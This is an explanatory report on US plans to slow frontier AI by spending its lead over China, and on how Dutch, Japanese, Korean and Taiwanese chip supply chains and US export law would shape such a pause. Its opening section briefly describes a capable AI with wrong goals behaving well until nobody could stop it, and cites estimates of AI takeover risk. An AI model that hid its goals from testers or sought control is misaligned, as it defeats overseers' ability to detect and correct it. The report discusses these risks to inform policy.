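# Allied chipmaking countries and a US-led AI slowdown: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

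## Plans that spend a national lead, and why chips matter to them

Some AI safety researchers want the US government to slow American AI development and use the extra time to make the technology safer. The usual objection is that China would catch up. Some plans therefore rely on the US lead, which would let the United States pause for a while without falling behind. That lead depends largely on advanced chips, and companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply most of the machines, memory and factories needed to produce them. Such a plan may therefore need the help of those four governments.

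The people who write these plans expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress could become very fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, gave the end of 2028 as a median estimate for when AI will take over this research in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Kokotajlo's main worry is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until nobody could stop it, so developers cannot rely on tests to expose every fault. Kokotajlo thinks that solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and that companies racing each other will not take the time.

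### What it means to spend a lead

The national lead is the time China's best AI developers would need to match the best US systems. If the lead is 12 months and the United States pauses for 9 months while China carries on, 3 months remain. A partial slowdown spends the lead more slowly. A year at half speed shortens the lead by about six months if the two countries otherwise advance at the same pace.

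All this assumes that China does not speed up. If Chinese developers move a third faster than expected, they make 12 months of progress in 9, and the lead is gone on the day the pause ends. Theft could end the lead sooner, since a spy who copies a finished American model erases all of it at once.

A US pause would also slow China's progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in 2026, puts the raw gap in capability between the two countries at about 4 to 8 months. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, similarly put the lag of China's top models at "several months or more". But according to the proposals, China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they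 practise distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have fewer new advances to copy.

Those two estimates imply that China, without new American work to draw on, would move at between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. At the midpoint, half speed, China would close four and a half months of a six-month raw gap during a nine-month pause, leaving one and a half months. Closing the rest at half speed would take China three months, so the United States would still have a three-month lead by that measure. But once American developers resume work, China has new models to copy and returns to its usual speed, which cuts the lead to about six weeks. Even on a favourable reading, then, a country that spends most of its lead restarts the race nearly level.

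Few of these plans would use up the whole lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the technical roadmap that accompanies one of them, in which the pause uses up most of the lead. When the pause ends, people hand the management of further AI research to AI systems they have come to trust, and those systems will also need some of the lead to proceed carefully. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could reverse a pause and speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. That would require good intelligence about Chinese progress. The project's own estimate of the gap spans a range of four months, and an error of that size would be large in a nine-month pause.

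The project's researchers suggest that a government start with the crudest way to slow its AI companies. It could require them to spend all their computing power on serving customers, leaving none for training better models. A milder rule would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish. Another would let companies use only AI models at least nine months old in their own research. Under the most ambitious version, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the company would have to keep it below a ceiling. The researchers think Washington could impose some form of slowdown today with little preparation.

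### The tiers of plans, and the labels that moved

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the options by how much political will they require and how much time they allow. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. Plan B requires only the US government, which secures one to three years of lead time. In Plan C, the leading AI company acts on its own and spends its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone is trying. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend more on the staff and leaders of AI companies than on governments.

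The AI Futures Project has used the same letters but has changed what they stand for. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the project, Nick Marsh also called Plan B "burn the lead". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Under this plan, the US government first builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AI that people can still control, and then spends the lead having that AI do alignment research. It works with AI projects that cooperate and sabotages those that don't, including Chinese ones. Marsh's Plan C, "slowdown", is a race between companies with little government involvement, in which the leading companies gather as much computing power as they can so that they have time for safety work later.

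In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the team, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the work over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". That deal is Plan A, and the scenario also sketches what happens without one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "burn the lead" is now the nickname for Plan C, in which the United States regulates its companies lightly enough to stay ahead of China, allowing a delay of a few months at most. Plan B, listed as "Fight China" in Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the scenario, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, does the same and also tries to degrade Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage.

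| Label | Greenblatt, October 2025 | Marsh, 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026, as described to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | International cooperation buys ten years | US–China agreement, with verification | US–China agreement, with verification |
| Plan B | US government secures one to three years | "Burn the lead": US government builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it | Spend the lead and fight China |
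| Plan C | Leading company spends its two to nine months | "Slowdown": companies lead, government does little | "Burn the lead": US regulation, costing a few months at most |
| Plan D | Small team inside a company | Race | Race |
| Others | Plan E: almost no effort | None | Plan S: shut it all down |

The meanings of "Plan B" and "burn the lead" in this literature depend on when a source was written. The plans themselves changed less than their names, since Marsh's Plan B already included sabotage. The nickname "burn the lead" moved to the milder plan, and Plan C, which was once about companies, came to include a government that regulates. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors, but says the same advice fits a US government that is willing to regulate but unwilling to sabotage China.

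A lead-spending plan is any plan in which the US government slows its own AI development and relies on its existing lead, rather than on any agreement, to stay ahead of China. Examples include Greenblatt's Plan B, Marsh's Plan B, and Plans B and C of *AI 2040*.

The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement with China. But its writers give something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario should perhaps have started with US domestic rules and approached China afterwards. In that order, even a supporter of a deal would start by using up some of the US lead.

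How much a lead of a year or less would improve safety is disputed. Kokotajlo calls three months plainly inadequate for alignment and doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers working without AI help. In an AI Futures Project example with illustrative numbers, the chance of AI takeover falls from 75% at full speed to around 40% if the United States regulates alone and stays ahead of China, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk. Greenblatt's Plan B supposes a lead of one to three years, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has about one year. A government that wants more time must lengthen its lead before using it to slow down, either by speeding up its own side or by holding China back.

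### Why compute is the part a government can restrict

Speeding up is an inefficient way for the United States to lengthen its AI lead, because American advances reach Chinese developers within months and China shares much of the gain. To hold China back, Washington would have to deny it something that AI development needs: talent, algorithms, data or compute. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, used to train and run AI models.

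Algorithms are the hardest to keep from rivals. The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Why America Wins* describes an industry in which everyone takes everyone else's ideas. Some of this is espionage, but much of it is ordinary. People read published papers, question a rival's model, or hire the rival's researchers and ask them what they know. A government could clamp down by moving researchers to a military base and taking away their phones, but many of them would quit. Data is also hard to protect, because anyone who can put questions to an American model can train on its answers.

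The United States can do little to limit China's supply of talent, since China educates its own. China has four times the population of the United States and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The essay still argues that talent matters less than it seems, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It modelled a research workforce a thousand times larger, made up of AI systems each as good as the best human researchers. Progress was only 25 times faster, because there wasn't enough compute to go around. The model rests on many assumptions, but company budgets are consistent with its result. OpenAI, for example, was spending six times as much on compute as on staff.

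Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them, stop them at a border and look for them afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, says this is practical because few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them. Most of the finished chips are also in data centres that are hard to hide, since they are the size of small towns and use as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Kokotajlo estimates that these data centres hold about 99% of useful compute. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in the matter, but people who would prefer a treaty with China say much the same.

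A lead in compute does not produce a proportional lead in time, though. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States held about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, yet it forecast that China would lag by only three to six months. A training project can use only the chips it has, and American chips are spread over many companies. The AI Futures Project expected the leading American developer to have 15–20% of world compute. If China gathered two-thirds of its chips into one national effort, that effort would have 10%. Pooling chips is one way China could speed up during an American pause without acquiring more.

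### From a design to a data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Morris Chang pioneered this business model when he founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987, as Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* recounts. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and lithography machines print the pattern of each layer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, has ever built the machines for it. A factory then cuts the finished wafer into processors and joins each one to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Without that memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Server makers fit the packaged chips into racks, which an AI or cloud company installs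 by the thousand in a data centre.

A government can interrupt this sequence with an export control, a rule that forbids companies to send specified goods, software or technical knowledge to specified countries or buyers without a licence. Officials can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. In 2022 the United States used such controls to stop TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. China still got a substantial number through loopholes and smuggling, but the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the restrictions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. The project also complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the rules, had a budget of only $200 million.

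Marsh separates controls on finished chips from controls on the equipment that makes them. Chip controls reduce the compute that China can buy now, but they give Chinese firms a reason to smuggle chips and build their own supply. Equipment controls slow the building of that supply. Marsh finds them somewhat more promising, but warns that they also spur China to develop its own toolmakers and could backfire in the long run. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls are a good idea at all. In its 2025 essay, the project expected that under weak enforcement China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and that strict controls extending to equipment and components could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. So if a pause comes in 2028 or 2029, the chips China has already bought or smuggled will matter a great deal. Equipment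 controls will matter more the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

The US government can order American developers to slow down on its own authority, but TSMC and ASML answer first to the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands. These plans mostly treat that as a detail. *Why America Wins* places TSMC inside the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the places outside the United States and China that host the key companies as "client states kept on very short leashes". He does expect other countries to follow the rules of a US–China deal in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but he regards including them as a nice gesture and not strictly necessary. Those terms are for a deal with China, and a plan that Washington adopted alone would need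 its own terms for the steps that other governments must carry out.

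## What the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply

A government can cut China off from a step in chip production only if few companies perform that step and most of them fall under its authority. Such a step is called a chokepoint. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 (100²) if one company has the whole market and 2,500 (4 × 25²) if four companies share it equally. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

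Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for each stage of the AI industry. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, so neither market counts as highly concentrated. The chipmaking stages score far higher. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, comes mostly from South Korean companies and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, a mainly Taiwanese business, scores 8,100, and Dutch EUV lithography scores 10,000.

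A chip factory repeats a cycle of steps for each layer of a chip. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the pattern through a mask, which works like a stencil. The factory bakes and develops the photoresist, etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and starts on the next layer. Making a chip involves hundreds of steps and takes up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

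### The Netherlands: printing the pattern

The finest line that a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics. Engineers use a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

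An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, which would be impossible in air, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nm. An EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm. With the standard aperture of 0.33 its limit is about 10 nm, and with the 0.55 of the newest machines it is about 6 nm. (Names such as "7 nm" and "2 nm" are commercial labels for generations of chips. They do not describe the size of any part.)

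An EUV scanner makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. About 50,000 droplets a second fly through a vacuum chamber, according to *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* by TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A second, much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that the tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The plasma gives off EUV light, along with other radiation.

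Lenses would absorb this light, as most materials do, so the machine steers it with mirrors. Each mirror has more than 100 layers, and Zeiss, another German company, polishes it until the bumps are smaller than an atom. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a standard EUV machine at €170 million to €200 million, and that of the newest type at about €350 million.

Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines. To make finer patterns, they expose the same layer several times on immersion DUV machines, a technique called multi-patterning. In its simplest form, the factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another method, which needs fewer exposures, the factory prints a line, deposits a film along both sides, and removes the line, leaving two narrower lines of film. Repeating this turns one line into four.

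Multi-patterning works, but it is slow and wasteful. A layer that needs four exposures occupies a lithography machine for roughly four times as long, so the same set of machines produces fewer wafers. Each exposure also needs its own mask and another round of coating and etching. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres out of place, the chip may fail. Even if each of a hundred extra steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, about one wafer in ten is lost. ASML, which sells EUV machines, says that a single EUV exposure reduces the number of masks and steps and improves the yield, the share of chips that work.

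Low yield hurts AI processors most, because they are among the largest chips in production. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, yield falls exponentially with chip size if defects are spread evenly across a wafer. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. At illustrative rates of 0.1 and 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 51% and 26% of such pieces would work. For pieces of 400 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 2026 design, the figures are 67% and 45%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size because it was relying more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and less on TSMC. Designers can save some faulty pieces by switching off the broken parts, so actual losses are smaller than the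 model implies.

ASML services and upgrades machines after selling them, which brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales for 2025 (ASML 2026). Many of those machines are in China. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts China's share of the machines ASML sold at 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

### Japan: coating, etching and materials

A lithography machine needs other machines to coat wafers with photoresist before exposure and develop it afterward. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip tools, leads the market for these coating and developing machines. It also makes deposition and etching tools, competing with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Multi-patterning uses all of these tools more heavily, because each extra exposure requires extra coating and etching. By keeping EUV machines out of China, the Dutch government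 has therefore made Chinese factories more dependent on Japanese and American tools, at least until Chinese toolmakers can supply substitutes.

Chinese toolmakers have come further in etching and deposition than in lithography. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a US bill that would press allies to match American controls, says Chinese etching and deposition technology is at or near the level that advanced chips require, but doubts that Chinese companies could quickly build enough machines to replace Tokyo Electron's.

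Japan also has influence over lithography through Nikon, the only company besides ASML with an established business in immersion DUV machines. Nikon sells far fewer of them than ASML, but if the Netherlands banned sales to China, China could still buy from Nikon unless Japan imposed a ban too. Nikon does not make EUV machines, so the Netherlands can block those without Japanese help.

Japanese companies also make most of the world's advanced photoresist. The main producers include JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical. A photoresist suits a particular wavelength and often a particular factory's process, so a chipmaker that loses its supplier must test a substitute and readjust the steps around it. Shin-Etsu and another Japanese company, SUMCO, are the two largest makers of silicon wafers. According to Akimitsu, five companies hold 90% of the wafer market. The other three are in Taiwan,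 Germany and South Korea, so Japan could not block the supply of wafers on its own.

### South Korea: memory for AI processors

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* describes idle AI processors as a common problem. HBM reduces this idle time by moving far more data at once than ordinary memory can. To make it, manufacturers thin chips of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and stack them 8 to 16 high. Thousands of tiny metal columns run down through the stack to a base chip. A current stack has 1,024 or 2,048 data connections to the processor, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module.

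Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 show how much a chip's memory matters. Epoch AI reports that they share processor silicon, but one can read 1.6 terabytes a second from memory and the other 4. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it has to read through its parameters, the numbers set during training. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes, each reading takes at least 62.5 milliseconds on the slower version and 25 on the faster one, which limits a single user to 16 tokens a second on the slower version and 40 on the faster. Operators normally serve many users with each reading, which makes the difference smaller in practice.

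HBM is difficult to make because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 98% of the time, only 78% of stacks work. Three companies have mastered this at scale. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) These shares give a concentration index of about 3,900, a little below Akimitsu's earlier figure, because Samsung has been catching up.

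Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). But which company leads makes little difference to the South Korean government, which has authority over both. Counting countries instead of companies raises the index from 3,900 to about 7,200. Even that understates how much of the supply lies outside the United States, since Micron makes most of its DRAM in Japan and Taiwan.

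### Taiwan: making and packaging the processors

TSMC makes most of the processors that use this memory. Its share of world foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), which cites the research firm TrendForce. Samsung followed with 5.9% and SMIC with 5.4%, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), which draws on the same study. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration of about 5,300. Demand for AI chips filled TSMC's 3 nm, 4 nm and 5 nm production lines, and 2 nm chips brought in revenue for the first time.

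These figures cover simple chips as well as advanced ones. Akimitsu gives Taiwan a 92% share of the most advanced processors, based on research published in 2021. TSMC has since opened an advanced factory in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. In its main method, CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, because ordinary circuit boards cannot fit enough connections for HBM in so small a space. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this work at about 90%. Because HBM is supplied separately from the processors, a government can restrict it even when a Chinese company already has the processors.

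All of these supplies are scarce. The IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that demand for TSMC's production and for HBM in 2026 far exceeds supply, and that some customers have offered double the usual price. It argues that chips made for China therefore take capacity away from American buyers, citing 250,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips as an example. If so, refusing to supply China would increase American compute as well as reduce China's. A lead-spending plan would benefit from both effects, provided the US government controlled how American companies used the extra chips.

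### What the allies need from the United States

The four countries also depend on American companies, which design most AI chips. Nvidia alone has 86% of the market for AI processors, according to Akimitsu. Three companies sell 74% of the software that engineers use to design chips. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third belongs to the German company Siemens but has its headquarters in Oregon.

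Applied Materials is strongest in deposition, Lam Research in etching, and KLA in the machines that find defects. These three American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron are the five largest toolmakers and together hold about 70% of the market. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix buy from all five. Some American tools have no easy substitute. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a Lam etching chamber as essential for the newest 2 nm transistors. But the US government does not always control what American toolmakers sell. The same paper found that Lam could legally sell the chamber to Chinese factories from its plant in Malaysia, as long as no Americans were involved.

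ASML needs American parts. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes light sources for its machines, and some early EUV research took place in American laboratories, as ASML's *Making EUV* recounts. The United States could therefore stop production of EUV machines. Germany could do the same by withholding Zeiss's mirrors or TRUMPF's lasers. The United States has less leverage over the immersion DUV machines that China uses, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes lasers for them. This kind of dependence is the basis for US rules that cover foreign products with American parts or technology.

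Cutting off Cymer's light sources would hurt the United States, because ASML could not supply EUV machines to TSMC and Intel, and TSMC would struggle to expand production for Nvidia. Memory makers now need EUV machines too, according to heise online, so HBM production would also suffer. Taiwan and South Korea could harm American AI companies more immediately by withholding processors and memory, but doing so would badly damage their own economies.

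The table gives the main suppliers of each item, its concentration index where the shares are available, and a rough estimate of how soon a complete cut-off would reduce the AI compute China can add. The shares are from 2025 or 2026.

| Item | Main suppliers and shares | Index | Effect on China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Nvidia (US) 86% | At least 7,400 | Within months |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% (South Korea), Micron 18% (US) | About 3,900 | Within months, once stocks run out |
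| Foundry production | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | At least 5,300 | Within months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC about 90% | 8,100 | Within months |
| Photoresist | Mostly Japanese companies | Not available | Within months, once stocks run out |
| Silicon wafers | Five companies 90%, the largest two Japanese | Not available | Within months, unless Chinese wafers fill the gap |
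| Servicing | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Not available | Gradually, as machines fail |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | China already has no access |
| New immersion DUV machines | ASML, then Nikon (Japan) | Not available | Mostly after years |
| New etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron | Not available | Mostly after years |
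| Design software | Three companies 74%, mostly US | 2,030 | After a year or more, with the next chip designs |

### How soon a cut-off would take effect

A cut-off reduces the number of chips China can add but doesn't affect those already running in Chinese data centres, which can last for years. Suppose China's AI compute would normally double in a year, and half of the additions depend on foreign processors or HBM. If all of those additions stopped on the first day of a nine-month pause, China would finish the pause with about 20% less compute than it would otherwise have had. That could help preserve a lead, but China would still have more compute than when the pause began.

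Withholding finished chips would take effect fastest, because data centres would be without the new processors by the following month. Smuggled chips and existing stocks would soften the effect. If TSMC stopped making new wafers for a customer but completed those already in production, the last chips could arrive up to six months later. A government could avoid this delay by stopping deliveries as well as new production.

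HBM is almost as important, because a processor without it is of little use for large AI models. SemiAnalysis' 2025 paper *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that memory would become the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026. How soon a complete cut-off worked would depend on China's stocks, and announcing it well in advance would give Chinese buyers time to build them up. Photoresist is harder to stockpile because it usually deteriorates within months.

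The effect of withdrawing servicing is much less certain. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to do this for China's advanced factories. According to ChinaTalk, some experts believe that all the foreign tools there would stop working within a year if the Dutch and Japanese companies also left. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), which favours stricter controls, says that China's hundreds of immersion DUV machines need constant servicing from ASML.

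ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and live in China, so Chinese chipmakers could hire them. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, for example, and the replacements come from Cymer or Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply lasers of its own, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts. Factories could also take parts from some machines to keep others running.

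ASML's experience with its own old machines suggests that the truth lies between these views. About 95% of the machines it sold over the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, still work, though ASML has had to redesign electronic components, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts to keep them running. Chinese engineers could do some of this too, but they would be working on far more complicated machines without ASML's designs or suppliers.

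Output would probably decline before many machines stopped altogether. An immersion machine makes thousands of small adjustments to keep its optics aligned, and multi-patterning tolerates very little error between exposures, so a poorly calibrated machine would first produce more faulty chips. After that, output would depend largely on how quickly machines fail. If 5% broke down each month and nobody repaired them, 63% would still be working after nine months. At 20% a month, 13% would be. Both rates are guesses, but they show why experts who disagree about repairs reach such different conclusions about a pause of less than a year.

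New machines take the longest to affect chip output. Even in a factory that is otherwise ready, a lithography machine takes months to install and test, and its first wafers may take up to six more months to become chips. A new factory takes years to build. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024, although it builds faster in Taiwan. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling immersion machines on the first day of a pause in 2028, the ban would have little effect on China's compute until 2029 or later. To limit China's compute during the pause, they would have to stop sales well before it began.

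## The view that US law can hold the lead without allied consent

Some people in Washington think the United States can act alone to stop Dutch and Japanese sales of chipmaking machines to China. Nearly every company that makes advanced chips, or the tools for them, uses some American technology, and the United States claims legal authority over what they make with it. If Washington can enforce that claim, it could tighten controls years before a pause and keep them in place during one, whether or not the allies agreed.

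*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, takes American influence over TSMC for granted and treats weak enforcement as the main problem, one that would be cheap to fix. It cites a recommendation from CNAS, a Washington think tank, to spend $57 million: $12 million on a registry of AI chips with random inspections, and $45 million on modernising the agency that enforces the rules. The project rounds this up to a few hundred million dollars. It thinks enforcement could determine whether the US lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts until 2035 or beyond.

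Supporters of the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill on chipmaking equipment, point to what happened when the United States barred its own toolmakers from servicing China's advanced factories. It expected its allies to do the same, but they did so only in part. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk, so American companies gave up valuable business while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept theirs. American officials have been negotiating over this since the Biden administration. ChinaTalk adds that the Dutch and Japanese governments already accept some American authority abroad, since they have tacitly let Washington use its rules to stop banned tools from reaching China through other countries.

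A statute would also be harder to bargain away, because a president can loosen export controls in return for something else from Beijing but cannot repeal a law alone. This matters for a plan to use the US lead for a pause, since limits on new machines have to start years before the pause, possibly under a president who doesn't want one.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

US export rules ordinarily cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule extends this coverage to other foreign goods, even if they contain no American parts. It has several versions for different products and buyers, which work in much the same way.

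The first test is how a company made the product. The rule can apply if the product results directly from certain US technology or software, as when an engineer designs a chip with Cadence's programs. It can also apply if the factory, or a major machine in it, results from such technology, so a TSMC chip meets this test if a Lam machine etched it.

The official then looks at where the product is going. Each version specifies a country, a company or a use, and most apply only if the seller knows of it or has reason to know. If the product meets both tests, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, even to ship it directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen.

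Suppose ASML builds an immersion DUV machine in Veldhoven for SMIC. The machine contains many chips, and almost every chip factory in the world uses American tools. In December 2024 the Biden administration issued a version of the foreign direct product rule under which one chip made with those tools can bring a whole chipmaking machine under US control. An etching machine from Tokyo Electron would also be covered. But the administration exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and left the licensing to their governments. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. A president could remove the exemption without Congress's approval.

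A foreign company that ignores the rule risks heavy penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Without proving intent, the government can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is larger. Selling a €70 million machine without a license could therefore cost its maker €140 million in civil penalties.

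The most severe penalty is a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply a company with products covered by US rules. In April 2018 the Commerce Department issued one against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE said its main operations had stopped. The department lifted the order after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its leadership.

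An order like that would hurt ASML badly, but it would do as much damage to American chip supplies as cutting off Cymer's light sources. ASML's managers know this, so they might doubt that Washington would issue one. Large fines and narrower limits on what American suppliers may sell to ASML are more believable threats.

### How the rule cut Huawei off from TSMC

In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to sell it anything covered by US rules. TSMC kept making Huawei's processors. It used American machines, but they did not become part of the chips, whose American content was below the 25% threshold.

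The department closed this gap on 15 May 2020 with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei and had 120 days to deliver chips already in production. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies, so in August the department extended the rule to those. TSMC's deliveries ended in mid-September.

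Huawei supplied about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC gave up that business although no new Taiwanese law required it to. Other customers soon took the production capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter in 2020. ASML might also be able to bear the loss of sales from the proposed controls. JPMorgan estimates that they would reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

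The effect on Huawei was severe. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor phone brand. It did not release a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor until August 2023, and that processor, made by SMIC, was a generation behind the last one TSMC had made for Huawei. A three-year delay would be more than long enough to cover a nine-month pause.

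The cut-off later proved incomplete, however. *Why America Wins* notes that the CloudMatrix 384, a large AI system Huawei introduced in 2025, used TSMC wafers and Samsung memory. Five years after the rule, Huawei was still getting both through loopholes, middlemen or old stocks.

Taiwan was also an unusually easy case. Its government relies on the United States for weapons and did not fight the rule. The Huawei case is good evidence that Washington can make a foreign company give up a major customer when that company's government does not resist. It is weaker evidence about the Netherlands, whose government has already called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

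### What the MATCH Act would require

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (text dated 27 March 2026) would require the Commerce and State Departments to draw up a list of equipment and a list of factories.

The equipment list would include any machine or component that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The same test applies to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Officials would have to list everything that already needs a US licence, the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, and every immersion DUV machine. ASML currently needs a licence only for its more advanced immersion machines, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). Companies could not sell listed equipment anywhere in China, except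 to existing factories owned by companies headquartered elsewhere. This exception would benefit Samsung and SK Hynix, which both have factories there.

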